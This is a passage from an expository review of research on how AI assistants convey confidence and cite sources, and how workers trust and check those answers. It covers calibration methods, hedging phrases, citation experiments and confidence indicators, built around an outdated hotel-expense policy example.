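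Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies on invented financial and insurance documents. The models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching the files themselves. Given only the necessary documents, they were right 83% to 89% of the time. When those documents were mixed into the full collection, accuracy fell to between 68% and 81%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether right or wrong. An audit of the marking software found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the software marks answers, which means that small differences between models mean little.

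In some cases, whether the model had finished searching was a better guide to whether its answer was right. The test limited how much a model could search, and a model that reached the limit had to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 88% of the answers it gave before reaching the limit, but on only 44% of the 25 it gave after. The difference was smaller for Claude Fable 5, at 87% and 72%. An assistant could easily tell the worker when it has reached its search limit, without relying on the model's judgement of itself.

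The same stated confidence may also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In a separate quiz about charts, average stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average stated confidence was only 89%. A reader who had learned to trust "98%" from GPT-5.6 Sol could be misled by the same figure from Gemini.

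Neither part of this study isolates how a superseded document affects a model's confidence. In Shams's test, leading models were good at choosing between old and new policies, but the test measured their answers, not their confidence.

### Turning a number into words

Most assistants express doubt in words such as "probably" instead of percentages. If a system has a well-calibrated number, it still needs a reliable way to choose the words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, propose a method called RALC, which works as follows:

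1. **Estimate the confidence.** In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and software groups answers with the same meaning. The share in the largest group is the confidence, $\mu$.
2. **Correct it.** Using questions with known answers, the software learns two numbers, $w$ and $b$, that bring confidence closer to accuracy: $\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\ln\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu}+b\bigr)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result back into a probability.
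3. **Find matching phrases.** A prepared list gives each hedging phrase an average confidence and a spread, based on how three language models rated sentences that contained it. The software picks the five phrases closest to the corrected confidence.
4. **Rewrite the answer.** Another model rewrites the original answer with the help of those phrases.

Suppose 18 of 20 answers give the hotel limit as 150, so $\mu=0.9$. If the software has learned $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, the corrected confidence is $\sigma(0.5\times2.197-0.5)\approx0.65$. The assistant might then write "The limit is probably 150 per night."

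Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. This version cut calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59% on average when they fitted the correction on the same kind of question. It also did better than telling a model to hedge. The ratings came from language models instead of human readers, but the researchers checked them against human ratings.

The method's reliability depends on the confidence it starts from. If the search returns the 2023 policy every time, all 20 answers will probably give 150, because they come from the same sentence. Their agreement then measures confidence about the document's contents. The correction in step 2 treats all answers with the same starting confidence alike, so it can't single out those from outdated policies. RALC accepts other measures of confidence, so a company could try one that accounts for a document's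 status, but Yeh and colleagues didn't test this.

Without such a method, a model's choice of hedge is at best a rough guide to its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions to see whether a model uses each phrase consistently, even if it doesn't mean what a person would mean by it. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this count over all the sentences with a given phrase.

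The model's average confidence when it used a given phrase was fairly stable within one kind of task but much less so across tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average from one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on the same kind of question and by 0.26 on other kinds. If "probably" meant 80% confidence on travel questions, it could easily mean 55% on tax questions. Different phrases also had similar averages, so a change from "likely" to "possibly" often meant little.

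Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A worker can therefore learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but usually not much from the particular hedge used.

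## Experiments on showing sources

A citation leads to a document the worker can read, while a hedge gives only the model's estimate of its own doubt. But if workers don't open the document, the citation mainly shows them that the answer has a source. Researchers have tested whether seeing that there is a source is enough to make people trust an answer more, and whether a bad source raises trust as much as a good one.

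### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the gap between one and five could easily be due to chance. *When Should I Trust This?* describes a similar result by Kim and colleagues, who found that sources made people more confident in their answers.

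Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each participant read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned people to six groups that saw it presented differently:

- **Plain:** the answer alone, with a notice that AI wrote it.
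- **Ordinary search:** the same answer, presented as a normal search result that AI did not write.
- **References:** the answer with clickable links.
- **Highlighting:** green on statements with support online, and orange on statements with conflicting evidence.
- **Social feedback:** a line giving the percentage of users who found the information helpful.
- **Explanation:** a short text, based on Google's own, about how the system works and its strengths and weaknesses.

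Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group differed from the plain group, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
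| Ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Social feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Reference links raised trust by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance would produce such a result. A difference at least that large appeared in 3% of the reshuffles, so the effect is probably real. For the difference in trust between AI search and ordinary search, the figure was 27%. The paper's conclusion that people trust AI search less therefore depends mainly on their willingness to share the answers.

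Links may have a larger effect for the kind of question a worker asks. Five of the nine questions concerned political disputes, on which people already have opinions. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming sources raised trust for factual or technical questions, while people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones. The hotel limit is a factual question, but so is how often adults need vaccines, and links had no detectable effect on trust in that answer.

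### Whether trust follows the quality of the source

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 87 of the 197 people who saw citations saw irrelevant ones, with web addresses that the software took at random from earlier participants' questions. The others saw relevant pages, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics.

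This is weak evidence that people trust answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. The 0.13 gain from random citations over no citations could be due to chance. The 0.27 gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain, because people could see that a citation was irrelevant only by holding the mouse over it, and they did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But the random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups of people or the questions they asked. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences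 look more reliable than they are.

People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that doubt led people to check, on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the experiment can't rule out that people doubted the answers because of what they found. People who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers less, so a worker who finds one bad link may still trust the next one.

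Li and Aral tested bad links more directly by replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one in seven of the nine answers. Each participant saw a random mix of the good and bad versions. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, which could be due to chance, and a drop much larger than 0.05 is unlikely. But any other links in the answer stayed valid, and readers had to click the bad one to discover the problem. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook one bad link, but not that they would trust an answer with no real sources.

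The two remaining answers already contained errors when Google produced them. One was supposed to list government policies against inflation but included policies against deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding the links still raised trust in this answer.

### Votes on answers with irrelevant citations

People in these experiments answered questions for researchers, whereas *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who brought their own questions to a website. Two unnamed AI assistants with web search answered each question, and the user could vote for the better answer. Users cast 12,652 votes in seven weeks. For about 780 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each claim with its cited page and label the page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim.

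They then estimated how each type of citation was related to the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=s_A-s_B+\beta d$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two assistants, and $d$ is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of irrelevant citations. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. LMSYS (2024) used the same method to separate the quality of a chatbot from the length and formatting of its answers. The differences are normalised, which usually means that $d=1$ is a difference of one standard deviation.

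The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Two equally strong assistants would each normally win half the votes. If one answer has one standard deviation more irrelevant citations than the other, its odds of winning are multiplied by $e^{0.27}\approx1.31$, and it wins about 56.7% of the time. If it has the same advantage in supporting citations instead, it wins about 57.2% of the time. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

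These figures don't prove that irrelevant citations lead users to vote for an answer. The citations weren't assigned at random, and answers with more of them may also cover more ground or be longer, and users generally preferred longer answers (a coefficient of 0.33). An irrelevant citation can also accompany a correct claim, and the answer someone votes for may not be the one they trust more. But if users had been checking citations and voting against answers with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would probably have been further apart.

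Users also slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. Both are sensible reasons to prefer another source, but they mean a company can't judge the authority of an answer's sources by whether staff approve of the answer.

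A bad source doesn't necessarily make an answer read badly, so it is unsurprising that trust depends so little on source quality. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that answers with untrustworthy sources scored no worse on fluency, relevance to the topic or scope. Only the reviewers' overall judgement of whether an answer was fit to publish partly reflected the poor sourcing.

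### Highlighting, feedback and explanations

Highlighting was the only presentation Li and Aral tested that lowered trust on average. They conclude that it lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but judging by their figures, green highlights may have offset the effect of orange ones. Some highlighted answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for those with only orange. If about half the highlighted answers had only orange, then those with both colours scored about the same as answers without highlighting.

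That could be a good result, because orange marked claims with conflicting evidence online, which readers should trust less. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we don't know whether they trusted the green statements more than the orange ones. They also spent about five seconds less (out of roughly 50) on each answer than the plain group, perhaps because they looked at the colours instead of reading closely.

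The software invented the social feedback by picking a random percentage, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35. Trust was 0.21 points lower with a low number than with a high one, more than twice the effect of adding links. The group's average trust hardly changed because the effects of the high and low numbers balanced out. A company that shows how many colleagues liked an answer could therefore influence trust more than by citing the policy. An outdated answer of 150 might still have a very good score from the years when it was right.

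The general explanation of how the system works had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. This fits the earlier point about general notices.

### Layouts and opening sources

If most people ignore citations, a better layout might help. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a disputed question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Participants had at least four exchanges with an AI assistant. One group saw no sources, and the others saw each source's title, website and a short extract in one of four layouts.

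*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison of the four layouts with 372 people. This time participants first watched a video on how to use the sources and had to cite at least four of them in the essay. The table gives averages per person.

| Layout | Times hovered over source details, 2025 | Times opened a source, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list that the reader expands | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 |
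| Card that appears when the reader hovers over a citation | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List under each answer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar with each source beside its citation | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 |

The high numbers for the list and the sidebar mean less than they seem to, because both layouts keep the sources on screen, where the mouse will often pass over them by accident. Participants in the 2025 study seldom clicked on a source. They did so an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards, and the other two layouts fell in between.

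Even people who had to use sources didn't read many of them. In the 2026 study, participants with hover cards cited 5.4 sources in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most sources based on the title, the extract or the assistant's summary. Hover cards may discourage reading because they show enough to make opening the page seem unnecessary. The content of the card therefore matters for company documents. A card with the title "Travel and Expenses" and the sentence "Hotels: up to 150 per night" would reassure a worker that they had the right limit. Adding "replaced in 2026" would keep them from using the old limit, even if they didn't open the document.

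Layout had little effect on trust. The 2025 study tested 48 effects on how people rated the assistant, and four passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, when chance alone would produce two or three. The 2026 study found no significant effect on trust, confidence or perceived transparency. He and Liu welcome this because designers can make sources more prominent without making people less satisfied. But neither study varied the quality of the sources, so it's unclear whether any of the layouts would help people notice a bad source.

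The sidebar did seem to help with essays when there were many sources. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, such as how well they combined evidence. Essays written with the sidebar tended to get better grades than those written with the collapsible list when the assistant had shown more than roughly 18 citations, and worse grades when it had shown fewer. The average was about 26 citations. This result is only suggestive, because the number of citations depended partly on how long people talked to the assistant. It also gives a company little reason to choose a sidebar for questions like the one about a hotel limit, because the answers would have perhaps one to three sources.

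In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The rates of hovering over and clicking on references were below 25% for every assistant, and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The rates were this low even though the students had been asked to judge accuracy, which might be expected to make them check more than usual.

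The twelve students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references. In a separate analysis, the researchers rated 1,517 references on qualities such as currency and authority. ChatGPT's references averaged 3.4 out of 4 for currency, while those of Hunyuan, a Chinese assistant, averaged 1.8. Qwen, another Chinese assistant, scored well on authority but worst on relevance. The sample is too small to compare the assistants reliably, and the versions tested date from July 2025, but the low checking rates agree with the other studies.

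| Study | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Share of cited answers where people hovered over a citation | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for the assistant with the highest rate | about 12% |
| He and Liu, 2025 | Clicks on sources per answer | 0.07 to 0.18 |
| He and Liu, 2026, with four citations required | Sources opened per answer | 0.25 to 0.93 |

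The last two rows show the average number of clicks divided by the average number of exchanges. With the same layouts, people opened sources about four or five times as often in the 2026 study. The studies differed in several ways, but having to cite sources probably mattered at least as much as how the assistant displayed them.

### Whether employees would behave differently

Participants in four of these studies, those by Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and He and Liu, received a fixed payment of between two and four dollars and lost nothing if they believed a wrong answer. By the earlier calculation, checking is not worthwhile under those conditions, so people who skipped the links were behaving sensibly. A worker who might have to pay for part of a hotel room has more reason to open them.

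Most of the studies also relied on ratings of trust, satisfaction or preference, which may not predict what people do. For example, the more credible texts about sweeteners didn't make readers keener to use sweeteners. A rise of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale may or may not lead a few more people to act on the answer.

Even a plain citation could also be much more useful at work than it was in these experiments, because an employee may know things that a stranger reading a web page doesn't. An employee who knows that the finance department sets travel limits can see from a link to a chat thread that the source has no authority. If they know the colleague who wrote "pretty sure it's 200 now", they may also know whether that person is usually right.

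But familiarity could also make employees less careful. They may trust anything in the company's own files, including an old policy that nobody has withdrawn. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the assistant. An employee who confirmed the hotel limit by opening the 2023 policy would make the same mistake.

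The faults in these experiments were also easier to find than many of those in company records. They were broken links and irrelevant pages, which fail on existence or support, and a single click would usually reveal them. None of the experiments varied currency or authority by giving some people a superseded document and others its replacement. A worker relying on a superseded policy could make every check these participants skipped and still book at the wrong rate.

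The study closest to office work is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people judged whether an AI tool had extracted the right information from documents. They had the full source text, selected passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations helped people decide quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. This is a reason to show workers the original wording of a policy instead of the model's account of it. But people in the study judged only whether the answer matched the document, not whether the document was still in force.

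No published experiment seems to have tested employees on answers drawn from their own company's records. A company could run one fairly easily by giving staff an answer of 150 with a link to the 2023 policy, randomly varying whether the link shows the policy's owner and status, and recording who opens it and what they book. Comparing experienced staff with new starters would show whether knowing the organisation helps people spot a bad source or only makes them more comfortable with it.

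## Experiments on showing uncertainty

Few people open the sources under an answer, so a company might want its assistant to express doubt where readers can see it without clicking. The assistant could write "I'm not sure, but the limit may be 150", or show a "low confidence" label or a percentage under the reply. Whether these signals help depends on how people interpret them and whether they appear on the answers that are wrong.

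### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Without such a signal, readers have to guess from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

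The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that their written answers didn't convey. Readers also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers had more confidence when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer, and they had the least confidence in a bare statement of about nine words. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, so the extra text made answers more believable without helping readers spot errors. An assistant that adds a paragraph of background to "150 per night" could have the same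 effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that hedges only when its confidence is low, by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates became more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when people had to answer the exam questions themselves, matched wording didn't improve their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. A worker who reads that 150 is doubtful has the same problem unless they can find the current limit.

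### Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong.

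| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Random hedges probably made people more accurate because this AI was wrong half the time and people trusted it too much, so almost anything that made them check was useful. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own internet search when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

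Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than general ones, but their evidence for this is weak. Although only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within groups, the general hedge lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person hedge did (from 79.5% to 73.4%). The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system.

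The exact phrase also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". At that rate, about half of readers would have relied on the colleague's "pretty sure it's 200 now". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. An assistant that shortens the colleague's message to "The limit is 200" could therefore lead most readers to accept a claim that about half would otherwise have looked up.

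Rathi and colleagues also tested whether hedges work the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model's answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they are a weak sign of doubt.

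To estimate the risk, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on emphatic phrases by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used one:

$$\text{overreliance risk}=P(\text{reader relies}\mid\text{emphatic})\times P(\text{answer is wrong}\mid\text{emphatic})$$

This gives $0.663\times0.113\approx7.5\%$ for English and $0.789\times0.149\approx11.7\%$ for Japanese. The risk was higher in Japanese even though GPT-4o hedged much more in that language. These are rough estimates, because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions. Still, a company with offices in several countries shouldn't assume that a translated hedge has the same effect as the original.

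### What people take "confidence" to mean

A percentage seems more precise than a phrase, but readers still have to know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview. Suppose an assistant finds only the 2023 travel policy and reports a hotel limit of 150 with "85% confident" underneath. The meanings they gave would lead a worker to different conclusions:

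| What the reader thinks "85% confident" means | What the worker might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | 150 is probably the limit, but a check may be worthwhile |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Some detail may be wrong, but not necessarily the limit |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The policy probably says 150 |
| The system has already checked its answer | There is no need to check |

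The first meaning is confidence in the actual limit, and the third is closer to confidence in what the document says. Even a well-calibrated number will mislead a worker who confuses the two. The last meaning is probably the most dangerous, because a worker who reads the number that way will take a warning that the answer could be wrong as a reason not to check.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Others objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common these views are.

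Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

About 95% said they check answers some of the time, though not always. That sounds much better than the low click rates in the citation experiments, but "some of the time" could mean rarely, and people may overstate how careful they are.

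### Labels, percentages and sentences compared

For their experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of six presentations:

- **No indicator:** the answer alone.
- **Label:** "high" or "low" confidence in small text under the answer.
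- **Bubble:** the same information in a more prominent speech bubble.
- **Percentage:** 85% or 30% confidence.
- **Sources:** icons for the sources under the answer.
- **Sources and a sentence:** the icons, plus wording such as "Plant experts agree" or "not all the sources I checked agree on this information".

In presentations that included a confidence level, right and wrong answers each appeared with both high and low confidence, so the level did not indicate whether an answer was right.

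The form of the indicator made little difference. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with labels than with percentages, and 0.16 higher with source icons than with percentages. No other difference in trust was statistically significant, including those between each indicator and no indicator.

Average trust is a poor measure of success, though, because a good indicator should lower trust when an answer is doubtful. A better measure is whether people responded to the confidence level. They rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap didn't vary significantly with the form of the indicator, so there is no sign that percentages (85% versus 30%) affected ratings much more than words ("high" versus "low").

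One reason may be that participants only rated a single screenshot, whereas a worker has to decide whether to book a room. The researchers also note that confidence indicators seemed to have less effect on the medical question, where people said they wanted them most.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate the chatbot again. Among those who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The differences between types of indicator were no longer detectable.

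One would expect this, because a confidence level predicts whether an answer is right and adds nothing about that answer once the reader knows the outcome. It could still help the reader judge the chatbot, since a system that gives its errors low confidence is more useful than one that doesn't, but a single example is little evidence of that. At work, people have to book the hotel before they learn whether the answer was right, so the relevant result is the small effect on first impressions.

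Warren and colleagues suggest that systems should lean towards stating low confidence, because confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant right answers do. Interviewees said a low-confidence answer that turned out to be right would be confusing but acceptable, whereas a confident error would put them off.

The experiment adds only weak support for the advice. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 points after a low-confidence one, but people who saw high confidence may have started with more trust to lose. A company that followed the advice too far would also label many correct answers as low-confidence.

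### Whether the hedge is on the right answer

In all these experiments except the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, the signal was unrelated to the answer's accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much that relationship matters. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person knows the target pattern but can't see which piece the model picked. In these recordings, the model picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

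The 210 participants read these exchanges and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Five groups saw the same moves with different information:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
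| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Accurate hedges helped about as much as seeing the board did. The hedges were worded the same way in both hedged groups, so the difference between those groups comes from which moves were hedged.

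The researchers knew which pieces were right and used this to put accurate hedges on about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34% of these moves, compared with 59% when the same moves had a description but no hedge. No real assistant could hedge this accurately, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

The other hedges appeared when the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was high, and 69% of them were on wrong moves. Participants accepted 41% of those wrong moves, compared with 57% without the hedge, a drop that could be due to chance. They accepted 49% of the right moves that the system hedged, compared with 87% without the hedge.

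By these figures, with 100 hedges based on the model's own estimate, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong moves and about 12 fewer right ones. With 100 accurate hedges, they would accept about 25 fewer wrong moves and just as many right ones. The estimate for right moves is uncertain because only 13 had a hedge and the researchers didn't test the drop in acceptance for statistical significance.

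Hedges that were right 69% of the time were only slightly better than random ones, which would have been right about 64% of the time because that share of the moves was wrong. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly random ones and provides little evidence about hedges of intermediate reliability.

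The share of hedged answers that turn out to be wrong is also a poor measure by itself, because it depends on how many answers are wrong overall. In the earlier worked example, only 22% of flagged answers were wrong, but the flags were useful because just 4% of all answers were wrong. The hedges in the puzzle study were less useful, because a hedged answer was only slightly more likely to be wrong (about 69%, up from about 64%).

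False alarms don't always do much harm either. Many people who didn't accept a move asked for an explanation or gave a clearer instruction instead of undoing it. An unnecessary hedge about the hotel limit wastes only ten seconds if a worker can confirm the limit that quickly. Easy checking may also be why random hedges helped in the medical experiment, where participants could look up the answer.

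There was little sign that accurate hedges made people complacent about the errors the hedges missed. People shown accurate hedges accepted 37% of unmarked wrong moves, compared with 51% without hedges. When the hedges came from the model's own estimate, people accepted 62%, compared with 56% without hedges. That increase would fit with people taking a missing hedge as reassurance, but it is small.

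### A general hedge or a stated reason

When an assistant adds only a general hedge such as "this may be wrong", the worker knows to doubt the limit of 150 but not why. If the assistant gives a reason, such as "a new policy replaced this one in March", the worker knows what to look for and can judge whether the doubt matters. For example, a worker who knows that the March policy changed only the rules on flights can still book at 150.

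If an assistant doesn't say why it is uncertain, readers come up with their own explanations. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people in the two hedged groups why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought it had trouble answering the question, for example because it had found conflicting or unreliable information. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human, or that its makers had restricted medical advice. A worker who thinks a hedge is there for legal reasons is unlikely to see it as a reason to check the travel policy.

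No published experiment seems to directly compare a general hedge with a true, specific reason for doubt on the same answers. Several experiments are similar, but each lacks an important part of that comparison.

Steyvers and colleagues compared hedges alone with hedges followed by an explanation. The explanations made readers more confident in the answers but didn't help them identify errors. However, the model wrote these explanations because the researchers told it to sound unsure, whether or not it had any reason for doubt. In one case, the model's answer about two carts that had stuck together was correct, but its explanation cast doubt on the answer by suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions. This shows that invented reasons don't help, but a fact about a document's status could have a different effect.

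The sentences about sources in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were closer to real reasons. People rated them slightly more informative for judging the answer than the speech bubble, at 3.50 compared with 3.34 out of 5. But the group shown these sentences also saw source icons, and "not all the sources I checked agree" doesn't identify the sources or how they differ. Li and Aral's orange highlights also gave a kind of reason, conflicting evidence online, but no group saw a general warning on the same statements for comparison.

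The most encouraging evidence comes from the group in the puzzle study that saw a precise description of each piece and no hedge. The description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of right ones, even though the model sounded just as confident. People could compare the details with what they knew of the puzzle. Similarly, "150, under the 2023 travel policy" gives a worker who has heard of a newer policy a chance to notice the problem, though it would be less useful to a new employee who hasn't.

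These results suggest that specific information is more useful than a general hedge, but they don't prove it. A specific reason could also do more harm than a general hedge when it is wrong. If someone has marked the wrong policy as replaced, a worker who is told it was replaced may reject a valid policy more firmly than one who reads "this may be wrong". A fair experiment would include false reasons as well as true ones, and would keep specific and general warnings the same length, since length alone can affect belief.

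An assistant can give a useful reason for its uncertainty even if it doesn't know whether its answer is right. "The only policy I found is from 2023, and I found no record of whether it is still in force" is accurate whether the limit is 150 or 180. Software can write this from the search results and the document's status field without estimating a probability, and the worker learns what to ask the finance department.

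## Whether people notice weak sourcing

A note such as "the only policy I found is from 2023" helps if it leads workers to question answers from superseded policies but still accept answers from valid ones. Average trust ratings can't show whether this happens, because if a note lowers trust, readers may have become better at spotting bad answers or just more suspicious of every answer. To find out which, researchers have to know which answers are bad and record how people treat good and bad answers separately.

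### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of which rest on superseded documents, and a reader flags those that seem doubtful. The *hit rate*, $H$, is the share of bad answers that the reader flags. The *false-alarm rate*, $F$, is the share of sound answers that the reader flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart, combines them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

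$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

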